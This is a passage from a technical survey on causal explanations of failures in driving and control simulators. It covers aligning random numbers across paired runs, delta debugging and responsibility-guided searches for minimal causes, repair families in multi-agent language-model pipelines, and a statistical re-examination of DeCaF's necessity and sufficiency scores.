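Suppose the sequence starts with 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, and people become infected if their number is below their risk. Person 1 has a risk of 0.5 without a vaccine and 0.1 with it, and person 2 has a risk of 0.5. Without the vaccine, person 1 is infected, the program uses 0.9 for the incubation time, and person 2 gets 0.2 and is infected. With the vaccine, person 1 stays healthy and needs no incubation time, so person 2 gets 0.9 and stays healthy. Vaccinating person 1 seems to have protected person 2, although the model contains no contact between them.

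The same could happen in a traffic simulator. If a car brakes early and avoids an event that requires a random draw, every later pedestrian may behave differently. Some contexts would then appear helped or harmed because the sequence of random draws shifted. In the extreme case, the two runs are as unrelated as runs with different seeds. In a system with a pass rate of 0.9, a change with no effect would then appear to help in 9% of contexts and harm in another 9%, with an apparent PS of 0.9.

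Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection of person 2", so that extra draws elsewhere don't change it. They also suggest a placebo test, which makes a change whose only effect is that the program draws additional random numbers. If the outcome differs from the original run's, the random numbers are misaligned, though an identical outcome doesn't prove that they are aligned. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that aligning the random numbers removes the unwanted noise from the difference between two simulations.

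### Is shared randomness arbitrary?

Even with perfect alignment, it is debatable whether two runs with the same random numbers show what would have happened to one run. Suppose a single random number U between 0 and 1 decides the verdict, and the pass rates are again 0.98 and 0.90. A programmer could make runs with the change pass if U is below 0.98, and runs without it pass if U is below 0.90. But the programmer could equally make runs without the change pass if U is above 0.10, which also happens 90% of the time.

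| Random numbers in the two runs | Helped | Harmed | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, low values pass in both | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 0.80 |
| Separate numbers | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.98 |
| Same number, low values pass with the change and high values without it | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 1.00 |

No test of either version alone could distinguish these programs, because their pass rates are identical. *TACC* (2026) notes that, for a pass-or-fail verdict, only the relation in the top row is compatible with a change that never harms. But this is not a reason to use that relation unless we already believe that the change never harms.

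The problem is worse when a run can end in more than two ways, as when a tester distinguishes crashes by the obstacle the car hits. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gives an example in which a run ended in outcome 2 of four possible outcomes. An intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Yet under one way of assigning random numbers to outcomes, the run would have ended in outcome 3 with the intervention. The paper proposes a method that excludes such results. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), other methods exclude them too, so this requirement alone does not determine which method to use.

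Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that deciding what an imagined world shares with the actual one is "a matter of imagination rather than science". They mention lawsuits in which American states sought to recover health costs from tobacco companies that had concealed the dangers of smoking. If the companies had published what they knew, people might have given up smoking and lived longer, which could have cost the states more. The claim for damages seems to require a world in which people were healthier but lived no longer. Neither comparison is wrong in general, and which one to use depends on the question being asked.

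In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) objects more specifically to sharing random numbers. A random-number generator is usually a detail of a model's implementation, and Beckers argues that such details should not determine what would have happened. If the model includes every real cause, the outcomes with and without the change should count as independent, as in the middle row of the table. PN is then 1 − q, the chance that a new run without the change would fail. PS is p, so the uncorrected sufficiency score would equal PS after all. This applies only to the randomness that remains once the context is fixed. Beckers accepts Pearl's method for deterministic models, so the objection does not affect the toy car.

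If the outcomes are treated as independent, a change with no effect gets a PS equal to the pass rate, which is awkward for debugging. Sharing random numbers seems more sensible when they represent something real that the change could not have affected. If U is the strength of a gust of wind, an engineer can reasonably ask whether the car would have stayed on the road in the same gust at a lower speed. If U only selects among a program's possible outputs, it is less clear what it would mean for U to stay the same. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares numbers of this second kind between two language models, so that both use the same noise when choosing each piece of text.

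Buffalo and colleagues defend shared randomness but agree that the modeller must decide what counts as the same event. In one of their examples, a policy changes which health worker attends a patient's clinic appointment. The random part of the infection risk could belong to the appointment and stay the same, or belong to that patient and worker as a pair and change. Similarly, if early braking delays a car in a driving simulator by two seconds, a pedestrian's decision to cross could depend on the time or on the car's arrival.

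The pass rates, their difference and the Tian-Pearl bounds do not depend on this decision. A tester who reports them next to the paired counts shows how much of the result depends on the decision. In the table above, PNS varies only from 0.08 to 0.10, but PS varies from 0.80 to 1. When both pass rates are 0.5, the decision could move PS anywhere from 0 to 1. If a system cannot be replayed with the same random numbers, the tester can compute only the pass rates and bounds.

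## Finding the smallest sets of causes with a limited number of runs

A scene with n removable obstacles has 2^n subsets of obstacles. If the car is a black box, a tester can learn a subset's effect only by simulating it. In experiments by Yaacov and colleagues, 400 runs on a short track with 19 obstacles took about 8 minutes. At that speed, running all 524,288 subsets would take about a week.

A smallest set, one that works with the fewest possible elements, is always minimal, but a minimal set may be larger than a smallest one. Some search methods look for a smallest set, and others accept any minimal set, which usually takes far fewer runs to find.

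### Searching by size

Suppose a car crashes into obstacle 7, which must stay on the track, and a tester may remove obstacles 1 to 6. Obstacle 4 diverts the car into obstacle 7 by itself. Obstacle 3 also does so, but only if obstacle 5 or 6 is present. Obstacles 1 and 2 have no effect. The tester knows none of this and wants a necessary explanation, which is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal averts the crash. Two sets qualify, {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}.

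An exhaustive search by size removes each obstacle alone, then each pair, then each group of three, and stops at the first success. Here all six single removals fail. If the tester tries the pairs in numerical order, the tenth pair, {3, 4}, succeeds, so the search takes 16 runs. This pair is a smallest explanation because every smaller set has failed.

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the smallest set of causes. With 18 removable obstacles, the search takes at most 18 runs if removing one obstacle is enough, 171 if two must be removed, 987 for three and 4,047 for four.

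### Delta debugging

Delta debugging saves runs by discarding many elements at once. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common approach to debugging. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller) uses it to shrink an input that crashes a program to a small part that still crashes it. That part corresponds to a sufficient explanation. To find a necessary explanation instead, the tester reverses the test and counts a set of removals as a success if it prevents the crash.

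The procedure starts from a set that works, such as all six obstacles:

1. Split the set into two parts and test each. If one works, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. If neither works, test what is left of the set without each part. If one of these remainders works, continue with it.
3. If nothing has worked, split the set into twice as many parts and repeat. Stop when every part is a single element and no remainder works.

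| Run | Obstacles removed | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | crash | try the other half |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | averted | continue with {4, 5, 6} |
| 3 | 4 | crash | try the other part |
| 4 | 5, 6 | crash | split into single obstacles |
| 5 | 5 | crash | |
| 6 | 6 | crash | try the remainders |
| 7 | 4, 6 | crash | |
| 8 | 4, 5 | crash | stop |

Delta debugging takes half as many runs as the search by size, but its answer, {4, 5, 6}, is one obstacle larger than the smallest possible. Its first split put obstacles 3 and 4 in different halves, and it discarded obstacle 3 when the second half worked. If the obstacles had been numbered differently, it could have found {3, 4}.

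In the worst case, delta debugging takes n² + 3n tests, which is 378 for 18 obstacles. If a single element produces the result, and so does every set containing it, delta debugging takes at most 2 log₂ n tests. Zeller used the method on a web browser that crashed while printing a page. Delta debugging reduced 95 user actions to 3 in 82 tests, and the page's 896 lines to one in 57 tests.

Delta debugging guarantees only that no single element can be removed from its result without losing the crash. The result is also minimal if the system is monotonic, meaning that removing more obstacles never brings the crash back. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, point out that monotonicity also saves tests. If the crash still occurs with obstacles 5 and 6 both removed, for example, there is no need to test removing either one alone. If no test gives an unclear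 result, the worst-case number of tests then grows only in proportion to n.

When there are few elements, a tester can shrink the full set one obstacle at a time, as with repairs. In a monotonic system, this always yields a minimal set in n runs. In the example, six runs give {4, 5, 6} if the tester puts back obstacle 1 first and works upwards, or {3, 4} if they start with obstacle 6 and work downwards.

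Real systems are often not monotonic, and a search that wrongly assumes monotonicity may skip a set that would have worked. In *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, Tao and Xue (2025) therefore skip tests with a probability that rises as earlier results fit monotonicity better. This cut processing time by 59% compared with one existing tool and 22% compared with another. They were shrinking computer programs, so the savings for driving scenes could be quite different.

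### Search guided by responsibility

Another way to save runs is to estimate which obstacles matter most and try those first. *Responsibility and blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposed a suitable measure, the degree of responsibility. An obstacle's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates the measure with elections. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1, because one switched vote changes the result. In an 11–0 vote, six votes would have to switch, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

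In the example, obstacles 3 and 4 have responsibility 1/2, obstacles 5 and 6 have 1/3, and obstacles 1 and 2 have 0. A tester who knew these values could remove the obstacles in that order and avert the crash in two runs. But the values depend on the explanations the tester is trying to find. Calculating responsibility exactly is hard even when all the equations are known. According to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), under the original definition of causality and with only yes-or-no variables, the calculation is as hard as any problem solvable with about log n answers to questions in NP, a class that includes many hard search problems.

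A guided search therefore estimates responsibility from random removals. Suppose the tester tries six:

| Obstacles removed | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | averted |
| 2, 5 | crash |
| 3, 4, 6 | averted |
| 4, 5, 6 | averted |
| 1, 2, 3 | crash |
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | averted |

The search keeps the sets that averted the crash and drops {2, 4, 5, 6}, because that set contains {4, 5, 6}. Each remaining set has three members, so every obstacle except 2 gets an estimate of 1/3. This is too high for obstacle 1, which has no effect, and too low for obstacles 3 and 4.

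The search then removes obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the crash disappears. If it breaks ties by number, it tries removing {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, and the last removal stops the crash. It then looks for a smaller set inside {1, 3, 4} and finds {3, 4}, which corrects the mistake about obstacle 1. The whole search takes 12 runs, including 6 for the samples, if the tester stores results instead of repeating runs. If the ranking had placed obstacles 4, 5 and 6 first, however, the final step could only have returned {4, 5, 6}.

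The same ranking can guide a search for sufficient explanations if the tester keeps the top-ranked obstacles instead of removing them. In a monotonic system, an obstacle with responsibility 1 belongs to every sufficient explanation, because sufficient explanations are hitting sets of the necessary ones.

### Results for sufficient explanations

Elimelech and colleagues tested guided search on 32 simulated crashes, eight each for tracks with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. They looked for sufficient explanations and compared an exhaustive search with guided searches that used 100, 200 or 300 preliminary samples. The table gives the median number of runs, including the samples.

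| Obstacles | Exhaustive | Guided, not minimized (200 samples) | Guided and minimized (100) | Guided and minimized (200) | Guided and minimized (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 205 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 206 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 207 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 207 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

Without minimization, the guided search with 200 samples needed about seven runs after sampling, but its explanations were much too large. Their median size rose from 5 obstacles in the smallest scenes to 7.5 in the largest, while the smallest explanations had median sizes of 2 to 3. With minimization, the guided search found an explanation of the smallest size in every case. With 15 obstacles, it took 399 runs with 200 samples, compared with 1,152 for exhaustive search. With 6 obstacles, sampling alone took more runs than testing all 64 subsets.

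The number of samples mattered because the minimization step tests every subset of the first set that works. A first set of k obstacles takes k + 2^k runs after sampling, which is 135 for seven obstacles but 2,059 for eleven. This is why the search with 100 samples did worse than exhaustive search at 15 obstacles. Each median is the average of the middle two of eight crashes. The search ignores obstacles the car didn't observe, and the exhaustive median of 1,152 is the average of 2^8 and 2^11, so the car must have observed 8 obstacles in one of these crashes and 11 in the other. The guided search needed a median of 1,161 runs after its 100 samples, about the average for first sets of 8 and 11 obstacles, so at the median the ranking seems to have ruled out almost none of the observed obstacles.

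The exhaustive search was also slower than necessary because it ran every subset, even after finding a small explanation. For a scene with 11 observed obstacles and a smallest explanation of three, a search that tried smaller subsets first and stopped early would need at most 232 runs, fewer than the guided search's 399. The results therefore show that the guided search needs fewer runs than an exhaustive search, but not that it needs fewer than one that stops early.

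### Results for necessary explanations

Yaacov and colleagues made the fairer comparison. Their exhaustive search tried subsets in order of size and stopped at the first that prevented the crash. They used two driving simulators, LiteRacer with 12 track configurations and the more detailed MetaDrive with 3. For each configuration they generated 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The guided search used 50 preliminary samples. Using more or fewer samples gave similar but slightly worse results.

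The guided search had the lower number of runs in every configuration, but the savings varied widely:

| Configuration | Obstacles | Exhaustive by size | Guided | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, segmented, long and narrow | 18 | 447 | 97 | 78% |
| LiteRacer, segmented, short and narrow | 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 | 27% |
| LiteRacer, sinusoidal, long and narrow | 18 | 745 | 580 | 22% |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 16 | 1,050 | 759 | 28% |
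| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 | 5% |

Guidance saved 22% to 78% of the runs in LiteRacer and 5% to 28% in MetaDrive. It tended to save a smaller share where exhaustive search needed the most runs. On LiteRacer's wide tracks with 19 obstacles, it saved 55% of the runs overall, but it saved only 29% on the narrow tracks, where exhaustive search needed about five times as many. One likely reason is that crashes on narrow tracks have larger explanations, which 50 random removals are less likely to isolate.

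The published figures may leave out the 50 runs used for sampling. The paper describes the figures as totals, but it also mentions MetaDrive configurations in which guidance saved fewer runs than sampling used, and no such case appears in the figures. If the figures did include sampling, the lowest guided figure, 52, would leave only two runs for the search. Adding 50 runs to each guided figure would make guided search use more runs than unguided search in 2 of the 15 MetaDrive comparisons and in none of the LiteRacer ones.

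Yaacov and colleagues prove that their search always returns a necessary explanation, however poor the ranking, as long as removing all obstacles averts the crash. But in the experiments, the search could not remove the obstacle that the car hit. If the car would hit that obstacle even on an otherwise empty track, removing the others would not avert the crash, and the guarantee would not apply.

Neither study compares guided search with delta debugging. For 18 removable obstacles, delta debugging needs at most 378 runs, far fewer than guided search needed on the hardest tracks. Delta debugging may return a larger explanation, so the comparison would show how many extra runs it takes to find a smallest one.

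### Finding every small repair of an agent run

Some purposes require more than one explanation. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) study systems in which several language-model agents work on a task by exchanging messages. When the final answer is wrong, they replace some of the messages with correct versions and rerun the later steps. If the system then succeeds, they call the set of replaced messages a repair.

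Suppose two agents, B and C, each send a wrong number to a third agent, which combines them. In one task, the third agent needs both numbers, and in another it needs only one.

| Messages replaced | Both numbers needed | One number needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | fail | fail |
| B's | fail | pass |
| C's | fail | pass |
| both | pass | pass |

Testing one message at a time finds no repair in the first task, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that neither message matters. Ranking the messages would put B and C in the top two places in both tasks, so the engineer could not tell whether to correct both or just one.

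Li and colleagues define the problem of *Minimal Repair Family Recovery*, which is to find every repair of at most q messages that contains no smaller repair. For each set S of messages, they replay the run r times with those messages replaced, and count S as a repair if at least a share θ of the replays succeed. The family of minimal repairs is {{B, C}} in the first task and {{B}, {C}} in the second. If "removing" a message means correcting it, these minimal repairs are the necessary explanations of the failure.

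The search method Graph-Constrained Joint Replay tests sets of at most two messages (q = 2), using a graph that records which messages depend on which. It first discards messages that have no path to the failure, then tests repairing each remaining message alone. Next it tests pairs, but only if the two messages come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both feed into a common later step. It skips any pair containing a message whose repair succeeded alone, because such a pair cannot be minimal.

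In a pilot with 24 arithmetic tasks and four agents, all running a small Qwen model, the method found the complete family of smallest sets every time. It needed 10 model calls on average, compared with 21 for exhaustive search. Testing messages one at a time missed all eight joint repairs, as did a language model that read only the log.

The pilot was very small, with only three candidate messages per task, one of them irrelevant. Exhaustive search had to replay seven sets three times each, for 21 calls. The graph method dropped the irrelevant message and replayed three sets, or four when it also had to test the pair. It therefore needed 9 or 12 calls, an average of 10 over the three kinds of task.

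On a larger artificial benchmark with 6 to 14 candidates, the method recovered all 90 families within its scope and reduced the average number of replays from 56.3 to 25.3. The perfect accuracy was expected, because the method provably finds every minimal repair among the sets its graph allows, provided that the replay results are fixed. The experiment is therefore more informative about the number of replays needed.

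The proof does not cover repairs of three or more messages, or joint repairs in which one message depends on the other. The benchmark included 30 cases of the second kind, and the method returned no answer for any of them. This restriction is serious because agents often build on each other's mistakes. The method also needs a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the graph's connections, the share of families recovered exactly fell from 100% to 55%. Finally, someone must supply the correct messages, which the researchers had because they introduced the errors themselves.

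### What an incomplete search can establish

A tester who has run only some of the subsets should claim only what those runs support. The table assumes a deterministic simulator and a set of k obstacles whose removal prevents the crash.

| Further runs | What follows |
|---|---|
| none | the set contains at least one necessary explanation |
| each obstacle put back alone, and the crash returns each time | no single obstacle can be dropped; in a monotonic system, the set is minimal |
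| every smaller part of the set removed, and the crash remains | the set is minimal |
| every set with fewer than k obstacles removed, and the crash remains | the set is a smallest explanation |
| every set with at most k obstacles removed | the list of explanations with up to k obstacles is complete |

If the system varies between runs, even the second row is hard to establish. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, compare three methods for such systems. The baseline runs every candidate 30 times, while the two faster methods first run candidates once each and repeat runs only when necessary. Valle and colleagues do not claim that any of the three methods leaves only elements that are needed. When they tried 50 repeats instead of 30, some searches took more than 24 hours.

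None of the first four rows shows that an explanation is the only one. In the browser example, the original page contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, and delta debugging returned just one. A second explanation can be more useful than the first. Zeller searched 31 compiler options for ones that would prevent a compiler from crashing. The first option found was a poor workaround because it might change what the compiled program does. A second search, with that option excluded, found another that worked. The remaining 29 options together did not prevent the crash. If the system is monotonic, this means the list of explanations is complete.

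A search can miss an explanation that overlaps with one already found. Suppose a tester has found {3, 4} in the six-obstacle example and keeps both obstacles on the track while looking for another explanation. Removing all the others does not avert the crash, so {3, 4} seems to be the only explanation. The search has missed {4, 5, 6} because that explanation requires removing obstacle 4, which the tester kept on the track.

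The tester should instead keep one obstacle on the track at a time. With obstacle 3 kept, removing the other five averts the crash, and a search among those five finds the explanation {4, 5, 6}. With obstacle 4 kept, removing the other five does not avert the crash, so in a monotonic system every explanation must include obstacle 4. Any third explanation must leave out obstacle 3 and at least one of 5 and 6. Neither removing {1, 2, 4, 5} nor removing {1, 2, 4, 6} averts the crash, so no third explanation exists.

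This reasoning depends on monotonicity, because otherwise removing fewer obstacles could work where removing more fails. Even in monotonic systems, there can be too many necessary explanations to list. With 18 removable obstacles, there can be as many as 48,620.

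## What the published scores show, and how uncertain they are

Ghazal and colleagues evaluated DeCaF on the automatic transmission, the chasing cars and the adaptive cruise control. Their searches found 402 failing tests that together violated 13 requirements. They tried to repair every failure with each of six configurations, which paired one of three ways of generating repairs with one of two learned models. They counted a failure as repaired if at least one of up to seven candidates passed in the simulator.

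Each entry in the table gives the share of failures repaired, the necessity score and the sufficiency score, in that order. M5 is the model tree and RF is the random forest.

| Configuration | Transmission (169 failures) | Chasing cars (177) | Cruise control (56) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, M5 | 0.46 / 0.42 / 0.98 | 0.00 / – / – | 0.61 / 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.36 / 0.71 / 0.96 |
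| Genetic algorithm, RF | 0.77 / 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.54 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.72 / 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, M5 | 0.93 / 0.53 / – | 0.59 / 0.13 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 1.00 / – | 0.82 / 0.55 / 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbours, RF | 0.51 / 0.71 / – | 0.65 / 0.16 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 1.00 / – | 0.61 / 0.62 / 0.92 |
| Random search, M5 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.43 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.86 / 0.99 |
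| Random search, RF | 0.67 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.26 / 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.89 / 0.99 |

The averages give each system equal weight, although cruise control supplied only 56 of the failures. Weighting every failure equally instead lowers the repair rate for nearest-neighbour search with M5 from 82% to about 78% and leaves the rate for random search with a random forest at 46%.

The main trade-off in the results is between high scores and the number of failures repaired. Random search with a random forest has the best scores, 0.89 for necessity and 0.99 for sufficiency, but it repaired fewer than half the failures. Nearest-neighbour search with M5 repaired the most failures but has the lowest scores, 0.55 and 0.88. Ghazal and colleagues explain that random search gets stuck in local optima and makes very small changes, typically to one control point. In their view, such repairs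 score well but are less useful across the wider input space. They recommend the genetic algorithm with a random forest as a compromise.

With a random forest as the learned model, random search found at least one candidate for 396 of the 402 failures. For more than half of these, no candidate passed in the simulator, although the model had predicted that they would. The low success rate therefore reflects errors in the learned model as well as the weakness of random search.

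### Different failures and different repairs

The scores cover only valid repairs, so each configuration is scored only on the failures it repaired. Suppose that, of 100 failures, random search repairs 46 with a necessity score of 0.89. Nearest-neighbour search repairs the same 46 with the same score, plus 36 harder ones with a score of 0.12. The overall score for nearest-neighbour search would be 0.55, as in the published results, even though it did as well as random search on the failures that both repaired.

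For the transmission, the published figures rule this out as a full explanation if we count one repair per failure. Random search with a random forest repaired about 113 of the 169 failures, and about 99 of those repairs proved necessary. Nearest-neighbour search with M5 failed to repair only about 12 failures, so it must have repaired at least about 87 of those 99. But only about 83 of its repairs proved necessary, so even among the failures that both methods repaired, more of random search's repairs were necessary. For the chasing cars, the two methods repaired about 46 and 104 of the 177 failures. These groups may not overlap at all, so the published figures don't allow the same comparison.

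A more likely explanation is the number of signals that each repair changes. The necessity test seems to undo one whole signal at a time, so a repair that changes only one signal scores 1 automatically. The transmission and the chasing cars both have two input signals, throttle and brake. Suppose that three quarters of random search's repairs changed only one signal, and that the rest did no better than nearest-neighbour repairs. Its necessity scores would then be:

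- Transmission: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.53 = 0.88
- Chasing cars: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.78

Both match the published scores for random search with a random forest. The three-quarters share is a guess, and other combinations would also fit. But the match shows that random search's whole lead could have come from repairs that could not fail the test. The number of signals changed in each repair would show whether it did.

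A method can also score well on necessity by repairing few failures. To correct for this, we can multiply the success rate by the necessity score, which roughly estimates the share of all failures that received a valid and necessary repair. By this measure, the best methods are random search with M5 for the transmission (0.61) and the genetic algorithm with a random forest for the chasing cars (0.39). Nearest-neighbour search with M5 gets 0.49 for the transmission and 0.08 for the chasing cars. These results give some support to the recommended compromise, although single-signal repairs still inflate the figures for random search.

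The same kind of selection affects the paper's significance tests. Ghazal and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour search with M5 beats the genetic algorithm with a random forest on every system, including the chasing cars (p = 0.025). But nearest-neighbour search with M5 repaired 59% of the chasing-car failures, while the genetic algorithm repaired 73%. The test seems to leave out failures for which a method produced no candidates. M5 produced candidates for 71% of the chasing-car failures, and nearest-neighbour search repaired 83% of those. The reported effect size of 0.452 is consistent with comparing 83% with 73%, since 0.5 − (0.83 − 0.73)/2 = 0.45. Counting all 177 failures would reverse the result. The paper reports no significance tests or intervals for necessity and sufficiency.

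### Cruise control and the missing sufficiency scores

Every configuration has a necessity score of 1.00 for the cruise control, which is the only possible score if the system has a single input signal.

The sources for the model suggest that it has only one external input, the acceleration of the car in front. Ghazal and colleagues took experimental settings from earlier work, including *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which describes this acceleration as the external input of the whole system. MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control* documents the original model, in which this acceleration varies during the run, while the driver's chosen speed, the time gap and the starting positions are constants. *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) also treats the car in front as the external environment.

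An example in the DeCaF paper requires a gap of at least 50 metres, but the cars in the MathWorks version start 40 metres apart. So Ghazal and colleagues probably changed some of the constants, though this does not suggest that they added an input signal.

The forced scores make the methods look more alike than they are. Without the cruise control, the average necessity of random search with a random forest falls from 0.89 to 0.83, and that of nearest-neighbour search with M5 falls from 0.55 to 0.33, so the gap between them grows from 0.34 to 0.50.

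Nearest-neighbour repairs have no sufficiency score for the transmission or the cruise control, so their average of 0.88 comes from the chasing cars alone. Random search scores 0.96 on the chasing cars, so comparing the two methods on that system alone reduces the gap between them from 0.11 to 0.08. Neither score is much higher than the base pass rate, which is roughly 0.90 to 0.94 for the one chasing-cars requirement with published estimates.

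### Necessary explanations compared with DeCaF

Yaacov and colleagues avoided part of the selection problem by comparing methods on failures that all of them had repaired. They used simulated cars that crash into obstacles, and each method had to find a similar scene without the original crash. Their method uses a third of its simulation runs to look for necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal averts the crash. It uses the rest to move the obstacles in one of these sets, leaving all other obstacles in place. They compared it with DeCaF, in its version with nearest neighbours and M5, and with a random search that perturbs the failing scene directly.

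With 400 runs per failure, necessary explanations and random search found a way to avoid the crash every time in the simpler simulator, LiteRacer. DeCaF sometimes failed, and its success rate was 85% in one setting. In the more realistic MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but necessary explanations had the highest rate in every setting. Random search did much better in this study than in the DeCaF study, probably because it tried its candidates in the simulator instead of relying on a learned model.

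The quality measure was the Euclidean distance between the original scene and the repaired one. Yaacov and colleagues report it for 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The table shows averages of their figures.

| Simulator | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer (60 combinations) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| MetaDrive (15 combinations) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

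Necessary explanations gave the closest repairs in 74 of the 75 combinations. This is too consistent to be chance, even though each combination had at most 20 failures. But the advantage depended on the number of runs. With fewer runs, DeCaF's repairs were about as close as the other methods' in scenes with 19 obstacles. DeCaF was also slower. It took 18 minutes on one LiteRacer track, while the other two methods took 11.

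Comparing the three methods on shared failures is fair, but the result covers only failures that all three could repair, which are probably the easier ones. This matters little in LiteRacer, where nearly every attempt succeeded, but more in MetaDrive. The definition of success is also weaker than validity. Yaacov and colleagues looked for scenes in which the system passes, but they describe their measure as whether the original failure is avoided, so a car that crashes elsewhere might count as a success.

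The study did not score the necessity or sufficiency of the repaired scenes. A short distance does not establish either one, since a repair can move three obstacles slightly when moving one would do. Even a repair based on a necessary explanation can include unnecessary moves, because the explanation is about removing obstacles and the repair moves them. Suppose the crash stops only if obstacles 1 and 3 are both removed. Moving obstacle 3 might still divert the car to safety by itself, which would make moving obstacle 1 unnecessary. A reversal test on each repaired scene would detect this with a few more runs.

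The comparison also used the DeCaF configuration with the best success rate, which has the lowest necessity score of the six. The other five might have produced closer repairs.

### What 50 runs can establish

DeCaF's sufficiency test runs 50 variants of each repair. A repair that passes in all 50 could still have a true pass rate below 1. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate, whatever that rate is.

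*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has this guarantee. Its lower limit is the pass rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper limit is the pass rate at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. When all n runs pass, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit L solves Lⁿ = 0.025. For 50 runs, L is 0.93. If 45 of 50 runs pass, the interval is about 0.78 to 0.97.

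The Wald interval, the formula given in many textbooks, is unsuitable here. It takes the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), so 50 passes in 50 runs give an interval of zero width at 1. A repair with a true pass rate of 0.98 passes all 50 runs 36% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Budde and colleagues also warn against the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, which contain the true rate 95% of the time only on average over all possible pass rates.

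To choose the number of runs in advance, a tester can use Hoeffding's bound, which Budde and colleagues call the Okamoto bound for pass-or-fail results. To estimate a pass rate within ε with an error probability of at most δ, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 runs. With only 50 runs, the guaranteed margin is 0.19. The bound is conservative. A Clopper-Pearson interval reaches a margin of 0.05 with about 400 runs even in the worst case, a pass rate of one half. Pass rates near 1 need fewer runs. For example, 72 passes in 72 runs put the lower limit at 0.95.

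These numbers matter most when the base pass rate is high. If 95% of random inputs pass, a repair that does nothing will pass all 50 runs about 8% of the time, so testing 100 such repairs would produce about eight perfect scores.

### Many runs of a few repairs

A published score combines runs from many repairs. Nearest-neighbour search with M5 repaired about 104 chasing-car failures, so scoring one repair for each on 50 variants gives about 5,200 runs. If these runs were independent, the score of 0.88 would have a margin of error of only 0.009.

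However, variants of the same repair share its changed inputs. If a repair is poor, many of its 50 variants fail together, and more variants of it say little about other repairs. Statisticians describe this kind of similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ. For pass-or-fail results, it is the variance of the repairs' true pass rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. With m runs per repair, the variance of the overall score grows by the *design effect*:

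1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. The table shows four ways 104 repairs could average 0.88.

| True pass rates of the repairs | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 5,200 | 0.009 |
| Half 0.98, half 0.78 | 0.09 | 5.6 | 922 | 0.021 |
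| 85% at 1.00, 15% at 0.20 | 0.77 | 38.9 | 134 | 0.055 |
| 88% at 1.00, 12% at 0 | 1 | 50 | 104 | 0.062 |

The paper does not report how much pass rates differ between repairs, so we cannot tell which row is closest. This affects the comparison with random search, which scored 0.96 on about 46 chasing-car failures. If ρ is 0.09 for both methods, the difference is 0.08 with a margin of about 0.03, so random search is clearly ahead. If ρ is 1, the margin is slightly above 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

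By contrast, chance cannot explain the difference in necessity for the chasing cars. With one repair counted per failure, random search scores 0.78 (interval about 0.64 to 0.89) and nearest-neighbour search scores 0.13 (about 0.07 to 0.22). Selection and scores that were fixed in advance are the reasons to doubt that comparison.

The design effect also shows how to allocate a limited number of runs. In the third row of the table, reducing the variants from 50 to 5 per repair would require 4,680 fewer runs and increase the margin only from 0.055 to 0.056. A tester comparing methods should therefore score more failures with fewer variants per repair. An engineer judging one repair should still run many variants of it.

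### Resampling by failing test

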